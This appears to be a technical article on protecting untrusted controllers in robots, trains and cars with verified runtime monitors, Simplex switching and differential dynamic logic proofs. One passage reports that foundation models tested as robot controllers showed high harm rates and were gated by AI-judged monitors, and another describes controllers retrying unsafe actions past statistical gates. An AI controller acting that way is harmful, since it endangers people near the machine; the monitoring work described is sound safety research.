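# Building untrusted controllers for cyber-physical systems with the help of verified monitors

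## Why the controller is left unverified and what watches over it

In a cyber-physical system, such as a robot, a train or an aircraft autopilot, software controls a physical process. Engineers call the physical part and its relevant surroundings the plant. For a robot driving down a corridor, the plant includes the motors, the wheels and the wall at the far end. The software changes in steps, while the plant moves continuously. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls a mathematical model that combines the two a hybrid system, and attributes the difficulty of getting such systems right to the physics and its interactions with a partly unknown environment.

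The controller is software that runs in a loop. It reads the sensors, chooses an action such as a new speed, and sends that action to the motors or brakes. The plant then moves under that action until the controller reads the sensors again. Each round is called a control cycle, and T is the longest time a cycle may take. A robot driving at 2 metres per second with a T of half a second can travel one metre before the controller can change the action.

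Developers normally test a controller to find out whether it is safe. But the state of the plant consists of real numbers (positions, speeds, angles), so there are uncountably many states, and each test follows only one path through them. A robot that stops properly from 10 metres and from 11 metres may still hit the wall from 10.4, if two branches of the code meet there. A mathematical proof can cover all the states at once, which is why *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) recommends proof as a complement to testing. Testing is still needed because a proof concerns a model of the robot, and every such model only approximates the real thing.

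### Why nobody proves the real controller safe

Proving a sophisticated controller safe is "typically intractable", according to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025). The problem arose in aviation long before it arose with neural networks. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a flight control system whose autopilot meets Level A, the strictest level of the software standard DO-178B. The flight guidance system that steers this autopilot is so complex that it only reaches Level C, but the flight control system as a whole must meet Level A.

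Learned controllers are even harder to verify, especially the largest ones. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider full verification of general-purpose models technically remote. They add that for many open-ended tasks it is difficult even to specify correct behaviour, and a proof needs that specification.

Control software also changes throughout its development, and no tool can verify arbitrary programs automatically, so Bohrer and colleagues judge it impractical to redo the proof after every edit. This objection would hold even without the other two. If a team spent six months proving version 12 safe, version 13 would still be unproved. A learned controller gets a new version with every training run.

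### The Simplex architecture

Historically, the problem of changing control software came first. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had improved a manufacturing process and demonstrated the improvement on a pilot line. The factory never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had shut down the whole process and cost thousands of dollars.

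The standard protection against computer failure, which ran copies of one program on several computers and used the majority's output, did not help here because the copies share their bugs. Voting also produced what Sha and colleagues named the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgraded ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

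The Simplex architecture drops the requirement that redundant programs agree. An untrusted controller, which may be complicated and full of bugs, runs the plant. A much simpler controller that the developers trust serves as the fallback. A switching rule monitors the plant and transfers control to the fallback before the plant leaves the set of states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. Inside that set, which Maderbacher and colleagues call the recoverable region, the untrusted controller can act without restriction.

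In the 1995 demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Sha and colleagues invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. They report that these changes could improve control but not worsen it. They don't say how many attempts were made, so this was more a demonstration than an experiment. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) then applied the architecture to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

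Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explained it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one, bubble sort. The fast program runs first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add or drop any, then checks that the result is in order. Bubble sort runs only if the check fails or time runs out, so the output is always correct and usually quick.

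Control is harder to check than sorting because often nobody can tell whether a single command to a motor is correct. Sha instead checks the state the command would lead to. If the fallback could still handle that state, the command goes through, however odd it looks. Simplex therefore gives no assurance that the untrusted controller controls the system well, or even sensibly. The untrusted component need not even be software. In Sha's first example, it is a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine.

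Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years, and the aircraft should always fly within the range in which those older laws keep it stable. Trust in the 747 laws rests on long service rather than proof. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, reports that engineers have since applied the pattern to flight control research and spacecraft autonomy. Ordinary cars now use something similar. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes the Mercedes-Benz CLA as pairing an end-to-end AI driving system with a parallel "classical safety stack". Kani does not explain how control passes between them, so it is hard to tell how closely the car follows Simplex.

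The switching rule is the difficult part. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) requires it to keep the system out of unsafe states and to use the complex controller as much as possible. These goals conflict. Verification tools tend to err on the side of caution, so the region they certify is smaller than the true one, and Maderbacher and colleagues point out that the system then loses performance by switching to the fallback unnecessarily. They also observe that the original papers, and many recent ones, assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. This is a strong assumption, because the whole safety argument rests on those two parts.

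### When the controller really is replaceable

Simplex is attractive because its safety argument covers only the fallback and the switching rule, so a developer can replace the untrusted controller without changing the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) examines when this holds and identifies a common design for which it does not.

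Suppose a gate checks each proposed action with a statistical test that wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions. If a controller keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes, and the test's errors are independent, the probability that one gets through within n proposals is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. A controller can do this without malice, because planners built on language models routinely retry.

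The repair is to certify the whole set of allowed actions at once, so that the gate succeeds only if the set contains no unsafe action. The controller must also have no other route to the motors, and the fallback must have its own safety certificate. Wan and colleagues then prove that the probability of a safety failure during a run is at most Σαₜ + η, where αₜ bounds the chance that the set for cycle t contains an unsafe action and η bounds the chance that the certificate fails. The bound does not depend on the untrusted controller, so it would stay the same even if an adversary replaced the controller halfway through the run.

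A fixed formula over the measured state and the proposed action fits these conditions well. The formula defines the set of allowed actions, and the controller cannot enlarge that set by retrying. The remaining risk is that the measurements or the model behind the formula are wrong.

### A guard at run time, a guide during development

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, obtain such formulas from a machine-checked proof, which supplies the verified parts that earlier Simplex work took for granted. VeriPhy is a chain of tools that turns a verified model into an executable program, and with its checks in place the control cycle looks like this:

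1. The system reads the sensors.
2. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
3. The controller monitor, a formula, checks whether the verified model allows that action in that state. If not, the fallback's action takes its place.
4. The motors or brakes carry out the action, and the plant moves for at most T.
5. The system reads the sensors again. The plant monitor, a second formula, checks whether the measured motion fits the model's physics, and the cycle starts over.

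A violation is a control cycle in which one of these formulas is not definitely true. Computers round numbers, so a comparison must count as a failure if rounding could change its result. The consequences depend on which monitor detects the violation. The controller monitor runs before the action, so the fallback can still take over and only performance suffers. The plant monitor runs after the motion has happened. The system can still raise an alarm or brake, but the plant no longer behaves as the model assumes, so the proof no longer applies.

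The monitors described so far run in the finished product and overrule the controller when necessary. Developers can also use the same formulas while they are still building the controller. They run a candidate in simulation, record each violation, look at what the controller was doing, and adjust it. A learning algorithm can use the same checks, for instance through a shield, which replaces disallowed actions or removes them from the controller's choices.

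The guide is needed even with a guard in place, because interventions disrupt operation. If the fallback is full braking, a train whose controller trips the monitor every few minutes is safe but stops too often to be useful. It is also a mistake to use the monitors as a guide and then ship the controller without them, because a low violation count in simulation doesn't show that the controller is safe in states that weren't tested.

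The untrusted controller can take many forms. VeriPhy allows a program in any language, provided that it cannot overwrite the monitor's memory. Engineers tune many controllers by hand. Bohrer and colleagues tried bang-bang control, which switches between extreme settings, and PD control, which corrects in proportion to the error and to how fast the error changes. Other controllers use machine learning. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a Simplex design to protect a mobile robot whose controller learned by imitating recorded behaviour.

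The newest kind of controller is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude. In *LEASH*, Huang (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with physical robots, and found generally high harm rates. Huang's remedy is again to monitor the controller, with gates that review the task, each action and each irreversible operation. The gates reduced harm for all six models, but another AI model makes the decision at each gate, so there is no proof that the gates admit only safe actions. The monitors in VeriPhy have such a proof, but for a much narrower idea of safety, such as not driving into a wall.

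### Safety, liveness and invariants

Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness means that the system reaches its goal, or at least always can. A developer needs both, because a robot that never moves is perfectly safe, as Bohrer and colleagues remark, but doesn't reach its goal.

A control loop may run for any number of cycles, so a safety proof cannot check them one by one. It uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, stays true through every cycle and implies safety. For a robot approaching a wall, a good candidate is "the robot can still brake to a stop before the wall". "The robot has not hit the wall" is too weak because the robot has momentum, so the condition can be true one metre from the wall at full speed and false a moment later. If every allowed action preserves the braking condition over one cycle, it holds after any number of cycles, and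 a robot that can still stop before the wall has not hit it. The condition also identifies the states in which braking works as a fallback.

### The notation of differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for proving properties of programs that mix control decisions with differential equations. In the table, α and β stand for programs, and P and Q for conditions.

| Notation | Name | Meaning |
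|---|---|---|
| `?Q` | test | the run continues if Q is true now; otherwise it does not count |
| `α ∪ β` | choice | either α or β runs, and both possibilities count |
| `x := *` | arbitrary assignment | x takes any real value |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | differential equation | x changes at rate f(x) for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| `α*` | repetition | α runs any number of times, including zero |
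| `[α]P` | after all runs | P is true after every run of α |
| `⟨α⟩P` | after some run | at least one run of α ends with P true |

An ordinary assignment such as `v := 0` sets a value, and a semicolon means "and then". Bohrer and colleagues use this notation to model a slow robot in a corridor, where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed, V is the top speed, and t is a clock.

```
ctrl   =  (?d ≥ T·V;  v := *;  ?0 ≤ v ≤ V)  ∪  v := 0
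plant  =  t := 0;  { d' = −v,  t' = 1  &  t ≤ T }
```

The first line has two branches. If the obstacle is at least T·V away, which is as far as the robot can get in one cycle, the robot may take any speed from 0 to V. Or it may stop, which it may do anywhere. The second line resets the clock and lets the distance shrink at rate v for at most T seconds. The safety claim is

```
d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ T ≥ 0  →  [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0
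```

If the robot starts on the right side of the obstacle, and V and T are not negative, it is still on the right side after every run, whatever the number of cycles.

The arbitrary assignment lets the model allow a range of speeds for the robot instead of fixing one. The set of actions allowed in each state is the control envelope. The proof covers any controller that stays inside the envelope, whether an engineer tuned it by hand or a neural network produced it. A controller monitor has to check whether some run of `ctrl` leads from the measured state to the proposed action, and the "some run" operator expresses this condition.

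A safety claim about what holds "after all runs" covers only runs that pass every test, so a model whose tests no run can pass satisfies every such claim. A liveness proof guards against this, and Bohrer and colleagues give that as one reason for proving that their model never forces the robot to get stuck.

### The order of the work

The developer first models the system, including the fallback, and proves the model safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, derives the monitors from the proved model, and VeriPhy can compile them, together with the fallback, into machine code. The developer then builds, tests, trains and corrects the untrusted controller against the monitors, and runs it with the monitors active. After changing the controller, the developer repeats the testing but not the proof. A change in the plant, such as weaker brakes, can invalidate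 the model. But quantities like T and V are symbols in the proof, so if the new plant differs only in their values, the developer can put in the new numbers without a new proof.

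## Writing a simple model and proving it safe

The model describes which actions are safe, without specifying which is best. A good train controller also keeps to the timetable, saves energy and gives passengers a smooth ride, but the model omits these goals because they don't determine whether the train runs past its stopping point. The resulting control envelope allows both a fast controller and an energy-saving one.

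### The corridor robot

The corridor robot introduced above, which may drive only if d ≥ T·V, is about the smallest useful example. Bohrer and colleagues let the robot in the model change speed instantly, so it has no braking distance. They justify this by noting that their real robot drives slowly compared with how hard it can brake. The model also leaves out steering and any reason for the robot to drive.

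Because this robot stops instantly, "d ≥ 0" is strong enough to be the invariant, which it would not be for a robot with momentum. Stopping cannot break it, since d then stays the same. For driving, the proof uses a bound that holds at every moment of the cycle:

```
d ≥ v·(T − t)
```

In words, the distance left is at least what the robot can still cover before the controller runs again. At the start of the cycle, t is 0, and the test d ≥ T·V ensures this bound because v is at most V. After that, both sides decrease at the same rate v, so the bound continues to hold. Since t never exceeds T, the right side never becomes negative, and therefore d doesn't either.

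The test is stricter than safety requires. With V = 2 m/s and T = 0.5 s, a robot 0.9 metres from the wall has to stop, although it could creep forward at 1 m/s and cover only half a metre before the next decision. A developer who wants to allow this can test the chosen speed instead of the top speed:

```
drive  =  v := *;  ?0 ≤ v ≤ V;  ?d ≥ T·v
```

The same proof still works, because it only ever needed d ≥ T·v at the start of the cycle.

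### The train

The train model below is a variant of one that *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier work on the European Train Control System. The train is at position p, moves at speed v, and must not pass point e, the end of the track the network has cleared. It can accelerate at up to A and brake at B.

```
ctrl   =  a := −B
          ∪  ( a := *;  ?−B ≤ a ≤ A;  ?v + a·T ≥ 0;
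               ?v·T + a·T²/2 + (v + a·T)²/(2B) ≤ e − p )
plant  =  t := 0;  { p' = v,  v' = a,  t' = 1  &  t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 }
```

The train may always brake fully. It may also use any other acceleration that passes the tests, which together form the guard of that branch. In the long test, v·T + a·T²/2 is the distance the train covers in one full cycle, and (v + a·T)²/(2B) is the distance it then needs to stop. Their sum must fit within the distance left. The condition v ≥ 0 in the plant means the brakes can stop the train but not push it backwards.

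Suppose the train moves at 10 m/s with 65 metres left, T is 1 second and B is 1 m/s².

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance in the cycle (m) | Braking distance afterwards (m) | Total (m) | Fits into 65 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 60.5 | 71 | no |
| 0.5 | 10.25 | 55.125 | 65.375 | no |
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 60 | yes |

The limit is about 0.47 m/s². If the train coasts for one second, it has 55 metres left, but coasting again would need 60, so the controller must brake at 0.49 m/s² or harder. If it brakes only just hard enough to pass the test, it must brake fully in the next cycle.

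### The proof

The safety claim is

```
A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ v²/(2B) ≤ e − p
   →  [(ctrl; plant)*] p ≤ e
```

The invariant, v ≥ 0 and v²/(2B) ≤ e − p, means that the train can still stop in time. The loop rule in KeYmaera X requires proofs that the invariant holds at the start, that it still holds after a control cycle for every allowed action and every cycle length up to T, and that it implies safety.

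The starting condition contains the invariant, so the invariant holds at the start without further proof. Safety also follows easily, because a braking distance is never negative, so if it fits into e − p, then p is at most e.

The work is in the control cycle. Let s = p + v²/(2B), the point where the train would come to rest if it braked fully from now on. The invariant then amounts to s ≤ e. While the train moves, p changes at rate v and v changes at rate a, so s changes at rate

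```
v + v·a/B  =  v·(1 + a/B)
```

Under full braking, a is −B and this rate is zero, so s doesn't change. For any other allowed acceleration the rate is zero or positive, so s is furthest along the track at the end of the longest possible cycle. It then equals p + v·T + a·T²/2 + (v + a·T)²/(2B), which the guard ensures is at most e. The invariant therefore holds throughout the cycle, which completes the proof.

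The claim is false without the short test v + a·T ≥ 0. If a train brakes gently from a low speed and stops before the cycle ends, the long test treats it as if it then rolled backwards, so the total distance comes out too small. Take a speed of 0.2 m/s, an acceleration of −0.4 m/s² and 3 centimetres left, with T and B as before. The formula gives 2 centimetres, so the action passes, but the train needs 5 centimetres and ends up 2 centimetres too far. That overshoot is harmless, but with T = 10 seconds and a speed of 2 m/s the same mistake comes to 2 metres.

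The mistake is easy to make because the formula is correct in the simpler model, where the train can only accelerate at A or brake at B, and v + A·T can't be negative. Feng and colleagues also print a version in which the controller picks any acceleration in the range, and its guard lacks the extra condition. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) includes the condition in a model of a self-driving car. Full braking has its own branch because at low speed it stops the train in the middle of a cycle, and the condition would then rule out this fallback.

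Bohrer and colleagues report that for models of this size, KeYmaera X usually finds the proof automatically once it is given the invariants. A person still has to find the invariants and write a model worth proving safe.

### How much to leave open

Platzer recommends making the model imprecise on purpose, even about things the designer knows. A car's software may use the distance, the gear, the engine speed and the passengers' comfort to decide when to accelerate. The designer can model all this as a free choice between accelerating and braking, which is much easier to reason about.

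A model with too few control options can make the monitor reject safe actions. If the model only lets the example train accelerate at 1 m/s² or brake fully, then with 65 metres left the train has to brake fully, because accelerating would need 71 metres. Coasting would also be safe, but the model doesn't include it, so a monitor derived from the model would reject it. A developer who expects the untrusted controller to coast should add coasting to the model before starting the proof.

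The physics also needs simplifying. Ishii worked with Autoware, an open-source program for driving cars, and first wrote down a fairly faithful model of how it follows a planned path. That model contains sines and cosines of the car's heading, which make its properties difficult to prove in KeYmaera X. Ishii therefore proved a simpler model, adapted from the waypoint-following study by Bohrer and colleagues. It describes the world as seen from the car, so that the next waypoint, at position (x, y), approaches along an arc of curvature k:

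```
x' = v·(k·y − 1),   y' = −v·k·x,   v' = a
```

The simplified model drops the trigonometry and Autoware's own steering and speed formulas, and lets the controller choose any curvature and acceleration that pass the tests. The proof doesn't show that the real software stays within the model, so Ishii had to check that separately by monitoring simulated drives.

### What a tolerance costs

No car follows an arc exactly, so Ishii's model requires the car to come within a tolerance ε of the waypoint, at a speed between two bounds. A larger ε makes the model easier to comply with but weakens the result, because a car within two metres of the waypoint may be in the next lane.

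The tolerance ε also increases the distance the car needs. One condition in the model ensures that a slow car can reach the minimum speed before the waypoint, and the tolerance multiplies the distance required for this by (1 + |k|ε)² and then adds ε. On a bend with a radius of 10 metres, an ε of 1 metre adds 21% and another metre. An ε of 0.3 metres adds about 6% and 30 centimetres.

The tolerance cannot be smaller than the real vehicle's driving error. In the simulations, Autoware reached its targets to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s, so a tolerance of 10 centimetres would have produced violations even in ordinary driving. The two speed bounds must also be at least A·T and B·T apart, or the car's speed could cross the permitted range in a single control cycle of accelerating or braking.

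### Which quantities stay symbols

The train model uses the symbols A, B, T and e rather than fixed numbers, so the proof still holds if wet rails reduce the braking rate from 1 to 0.8 m/s². The guard becomes stricter, because coasting at 10 m/s now needs 72.5 metres instead of 60. With 65 metres left, the train has to brake, and it can still stop in time because full braking takes 62.5 metres.

Symbols make the proof harder, though. The last steps require solving inequalities over the real numbers, and the standard method's worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. It therefore makes sense to keep symbols only for quantities that differ between vehicles or change with wear and weather, and to give the rest fixed values. For quantities that are unknown until the vehicle is running, Feng and colleagues give the model bounds that tighten as measurements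 come in.

### How a faulty model passes the proof

If a developer forgets an assumption, the proof usually fails and the developer finds out. Platzer gives the example of proving that a ball dropped from height H never rises above H. This is false if someone throws the ball instead, so the proof fails until the model includes the assumption that the initial speed is zero.

An extra assumption, by contrast, makes the proof easier. The extreme case, noted earlier, is a model whose tests no run can pass. Suppose the developer of the train model leaves out the braking branch and mixes up a sign, so that the tests require both a ≥ 0 and a ≤ −B. No run can complete even one control cycle, so KeYmaera X will correctly prove that this train never passes e. Contradictory starting conditions have the same effect.

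The remedy is to prove one more formula, here with Inv for the invariant together with the assumptions about A, B and T:

```
Inv  →  ⟨ctrl⟩ true
```

The controller must have at least one action available in every state the invariant allows. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) includes this requirement in its definition of a correct envelope. The train model meets it because the controller can always brake fully, without passing any test.

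This check can miss a faulty controller. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) built two car models, each with plenty of runs and a faulty controller, and proved both safe in KeYmaera X.

In one of them, the car must stop before an obstacle. Perception updates the obstacle's position every cycle, and the model assumes that the obstacle is always at least one braking distance away. This seems fair because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of the car. But the controller only tests whether the car would reach the obstacle within the next cycle, and ignores the distance needed to stop afterwards.

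Suppose a car stands 1 metre from the obstacle, with T = 1 second. It accelerates at 1.8 m/s², which the test allows. One second later it has moved 90 centimetres, so it has 10 centimetres left but needs 54 to stop, and it should crash. But in the next cycle the model again assumes that the obstacle is at least 54 centimetres away, which discards every run except those in which the obstacle has suddenly jumped farther away.

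Selvaraj and colleagues detect this with an extra condition on the invariant. In every state that the invariant allows, the model must have a run in which the obstacle stays where it is. The original invariant, "the car has not passed the obstacle", fails this condition. A stronger one, "the car can still stop before the obstacle", satisfies it, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve this stronger invariant, so the proof correctly fails. The corrected controller adds the braking distance to its test, which gives the test the same form as the train's guard. A run-time monitor would not have made the faulty version safe, because it would detect that the obstacle is too close only after the car had accelerated.

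In their other model, the untrusted controller proposes an acceleration and a safety controller overrides it if necessary. The model assumes that the untrusted controller never proposes an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its braking distance. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car is safe whatever the safety controller does, and even a broken safety controller can be proved safe. The proof therefore depends on how the untrusted controller behaves, although it is the only component that nobody has verified.

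To find such a fault, the developer can delete the safety controller from the model and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the original proof showed nothing about the safety controller. The train model also passes this test, because without the guard a train standing at e could accelerate, so the proof fails.

### Computing the envelope automatically

Kabra and colleagues observe that engineers are good at listing the possible actions and writing down the physics, but find it much harder to state the exact conditions for each action, and that most first attempts are wrong. Their tool CESAR fills in these conditions. The developer supplies the safety condition and a model with blanks for the invariant and the guards.

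CESAR treats the problem as a game. The controller picks actions, the environment decides how long each cycle lasts, and the controller wins if the system stays safe forever. The best possible invariant is the set of all states from which the controller can win. In general, nobody can calculate this set directly because the game never ends. CESAR therefore starts with a simpler game in which the controller picks one action and keeps to it.

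For the train, that action is braking. Braking in every cycle has the same effect as braking continuously, so CESAR can drop the loop and solve the equations of motion. The result is v²/(2B) < e − p, the invariant from above with a strict inequality. CESAR then derives the guard by working out when one cycle of acceleration at A leaves this condition true.

Sometimes one action is not enough. In one test problem, a robot moves at a fixed speed V, either left or down, through a corridor with a corner. In the horizontal part, it has to go left and then turn down at the corner. CESAR therefore lets the controller switch actions once, then twice, and so on, until another switch no longer enlarges the invariant. For the corridor, it found that one switch is enough if V·T is smaller than the corridor's width, because a faster robot might pass the corner between two decisions.

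Kabra and colleagues tried CESAR on eight problems. It took 14 to 49 seconds on each, and KeYmaera X confirmed all eight envelopes. Six were also optimal, meaning that no correct envelope could allow more. The two exceptions were a parachute and a steered robot, whose equations of motion have no solution that the tool can express exactly.

CESAR handles only models of a fixed form, with a finite list of actions and no opponent. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that removes both restrictions. It can model a car ahead that may brake suddenly at any time, or a surgical robot that may damp the surgeon's movements by any amount. For each decision in the program, it computes a formula for the states from which the controller can still win. These formulas contain no quantifiers, only polynomial inequalities joined by "and", "or"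 and "not", so a computer can check them quickly while the system runs.

The new tool solved five problems that CESAR could not, in 21 to 233 seconds each. On 25 randomly generated obstacle courses for a quadcopter, it found 17 envelopes and ran out of time on the other eight, while an older program called NYCS solved all 25. But NYCS needs a concrete number for every quantity and couldn't solve any of the problems that had symbols in place of numbers. The new tool is therefore more useful, though slower, for a developer who wants one envelope for many vehicles.

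### Language models as proof writers

For harder systems, an expert has traditionally had to guide the prover by hand. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) gave this job to GPT-5 in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*. The language model analyses the problem, then writes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again.

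They tested this on five problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X solved none of them with its own automation, but solved all five with GPT-5, each within eight runs and $24 of model calls. When GPT-5 received a plain list of its earlier attempts instead of the summaries, it solved only two. One of the five proofs had previously taken a human expert three days.

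In another of the problems, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers, but can release more animals only at unpredictable times. The proof needs the idea of raising both populations to the point where they balance each other, since they then stay there until the next chance to release animals, however long that takes. GPT-5 turned this idea into a 49-line proof script.

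When GPT-5 also had to find the envelope, the pipeline succeeded on four of the five problems. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the fifth may now be solvable.

KeYmaera X checks every proof, so a wrong suggestion from GPT-5 costs money but cannot produce a false theorem. The prover does not check whether the model of the system makes sense. A language model could also find the proof for the car whose obstacle jumps out of the way, and the developer is less likely to notice the flaw if nobody works through the proof by hand. The additional checks of Selvaraj and colleagues are also dL formulas, so the same pipeline could try to prove them.

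## Deriving the monitors from the proof

A safety proof covers every run of the model. It also covers the real robot as long as the robot does only what the model allows, so the monitors have to check that it does. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive the formulas for this check automatically.

The monitor has to reject an unsafe action before it happens. Monitoring the safety condition itself would be simpler, but "the robot has not hit the wall" only becomes false when the robot hits the wall. Checking the invariant only in the current state is also too late. The train from the last section, at 10 m/s with 65 metres left, satisfies the invariant. After one second of acceleration at 1 m/s², it has 54.5 metres left and needs 60.5 to stop, so the invariant is false and the fallback can no longer stop the train in time.

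### From an endless loop to plain arithmetic

ModelPlex compares two states. Plain letters stand for the values before, and letters with a plus sign for the values after. For the corridor robot these are the distance d, the speed v and the clock t. The question is whether some run of the model leads from the first state to the second, which dL expresses with the "some run" operator:

```
⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ (d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)
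```

Mitsch and Platzer prove that this formula is true exactly when such a run exists. The formula would be a perfect monitor if a computer could evaluate it quickly, but a program would have to search through every number of cycles, choice of speed and duration of driving that it allows. ModelPlex therefore replaces it with a series of simpler formulas, each of which implies the one before.

The first step replaces the loop with a single cycle. A loop may run exactly once, so if a single cycle leads from the first state to the second, the loop does too. Some states take more than one cycle to reach, so this step strengthens the condition. Suppose the robot drives at 25 cm/s, T is 0.22 seconds, and the software misses a sensor reading, so that the distance falls from 20 to 13 centimetres between the two readings it does receive. Two cycles of the model can cover those 7 centimetres, but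 one cycle covers at most 5.5, so the one-cycle formula is false even though the robot's movement fits the model. The advantage of this step is that the computer only has to check each cycle as it happens, because if every cycle fits the model, so does the whole run.

The next step removes the physics. When the controller proposes an action, nothing has moved yet, so there is only a decision to check. A differential equation in dL may also run for zero time. It then changes nothing, but its side condition (t ≤ T for the robot) must still be true. ModelPlex drops the equation and keeps the side condition:

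```
⟨ctrl⟩ (d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺ ∧ t ≤ T)
```

This step also strengthens the condition, since zero is only one of the possible durations. The side condition must stay because otherwise the controller could put the system into a state from which the model's physics cannot start.

What remains is a small program without loops or differential equations. The rules of dL take it apart piece by piece:

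| Formula | Replacement |
|---|---|
| `⟨α; β⟩P` | `⟨α⟩⟨β⟩P` |
| `⟨α ∪ β⟩P` | `⟨α⟩P ∨ ⟨β⟩P` |
| `⟨?Q⟩P` | `Q ∧ P` |
| `⟨x := e⟩P` | P, with e in place of x |
| `⟨x := *⟩P` | there is an x for which P is true |

All five replacements are equivalences. The last one leaves a "there is" in the formula, and a computer cannot try every real number to check it. Usually it doesn't need to, because the controller has already chosen the value. If the formula contains v = v⁺, ModelPlex replaces v with v⁺ and deletes the "there is". In harder cases it uses quantifier elimination, the slow procedure for real arithmetic that also finishes the safety proofs. This runs only once, during development. Evaluating the finished formula takes time proportional to its length.

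An equivalent formula accepts the same actions as the one it replaces, and a stronger formula accepts no additional actions. A monitor may therefore refuse an action that the model allows, but it never accepts one that the model forbids. Rounding can also make the monitor stricter but never more permissive. Mitsch and Platzer represent each number by two floating-point numbers, one below and one above the true value, and a comparison passes only if it is true for the whole interval.

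KeYmaera X also proves each replacement as it makes it, so a bug in the program that chooses the steps can prevent it from finding a monitor but cannot make it produce a wrong one.

### The robot's controller monitor

For the corridor robot, Bohrer and colleagues treat the clock reset t := 0 as the controller's last step. The choice between driving and stopping splits the formula in two. The driving half becomes

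```
d ≥ T·V  ∧  there is a v with (0 ≤ v ≤ V ∧ d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ 0 = t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ T)
```

Writing v⁺ for v removes the "there is". The stopping half is the same except that it requires v⁺ = 0 and has no conditions on the distance or the top speed. Together with the model's assumption about V, this gives the controller monitor:

```
( (d ≥ T·V ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V)  ∨  v⁺ = 0 )
   ∧  t⁺ = 0  ∧  d⁺ = d  ∧  T ≥ 0  ∧  V ≥ 0
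```

The first line contains the decision between the model's two options, driving and stopping. Bohrer and colleagues used V = 25 cm/s and T = 0.22 s in their experiments, so driving requires a distance of at least T·V = 5.5 cm. At 6 cm any speed up to 25 cm/s passes, while at 5 cm only stopping does.

The conditions on the second line are easy to forget when writing a monitor by hand. The condition t⁺ = 0 ensures that the clock restarts, since otherwise the system would measure the cycle from the wrong moment. The condition d⁺ = d means that the controller may choose a speed but not change the distance. Without it, a faulty controller could replace a reading of 3 centimetres with 300, and later checks would use the wrong number. The side condition t ≤ T becomes T ≥ 0 when t is zero. V ≥ 0 repeats an assumption of the safety claim, so the monitor also fails if the configured top speed is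 negative.

When the developer changes the model, the derived monitor changes with it. If the model uses the more permissive test from the last section, which compares the distance with T·v instead of T·V, the same derivation produces d ≥ T·v⁺. At a distance of 5 centimetres, the robot may then drive at up to 22.7 cm/s. The train's monitor mainly checks that the guard holds with the proposed acceleration a⁺ in place of a, or that a⁺ = −B, which is full braking.

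### The robot's plant monitor

To check the motion afterwards, Mitsch and Platzer originally used what they call a model monitor, which covers the whole cycle at once. To derive it, ModelPlex solves the differential equation instead of skipping it. For the robot, the part about motion would be

```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T  ∧  d⁺ = d − v·t⁺
```

No real robot satisfies this equation. The motors and the distance sensor are never perfectly accurate, so the monitor would raise an alarm in practically every cycle. Bohrer and colleagues therefore go back to the safety proof and look at what it used. It never needed the exact position, only the side condition t ≤ T and the bound d ≥ v·(T − t). They turn these into the plant monitor:

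```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T  ∧  d⁺ ≥ v·(T − t⁺)
```

The first part fails if the cycle took too long. The second part requires that the robot be able to keep driving at speed v until time T without reaching the obstacle.

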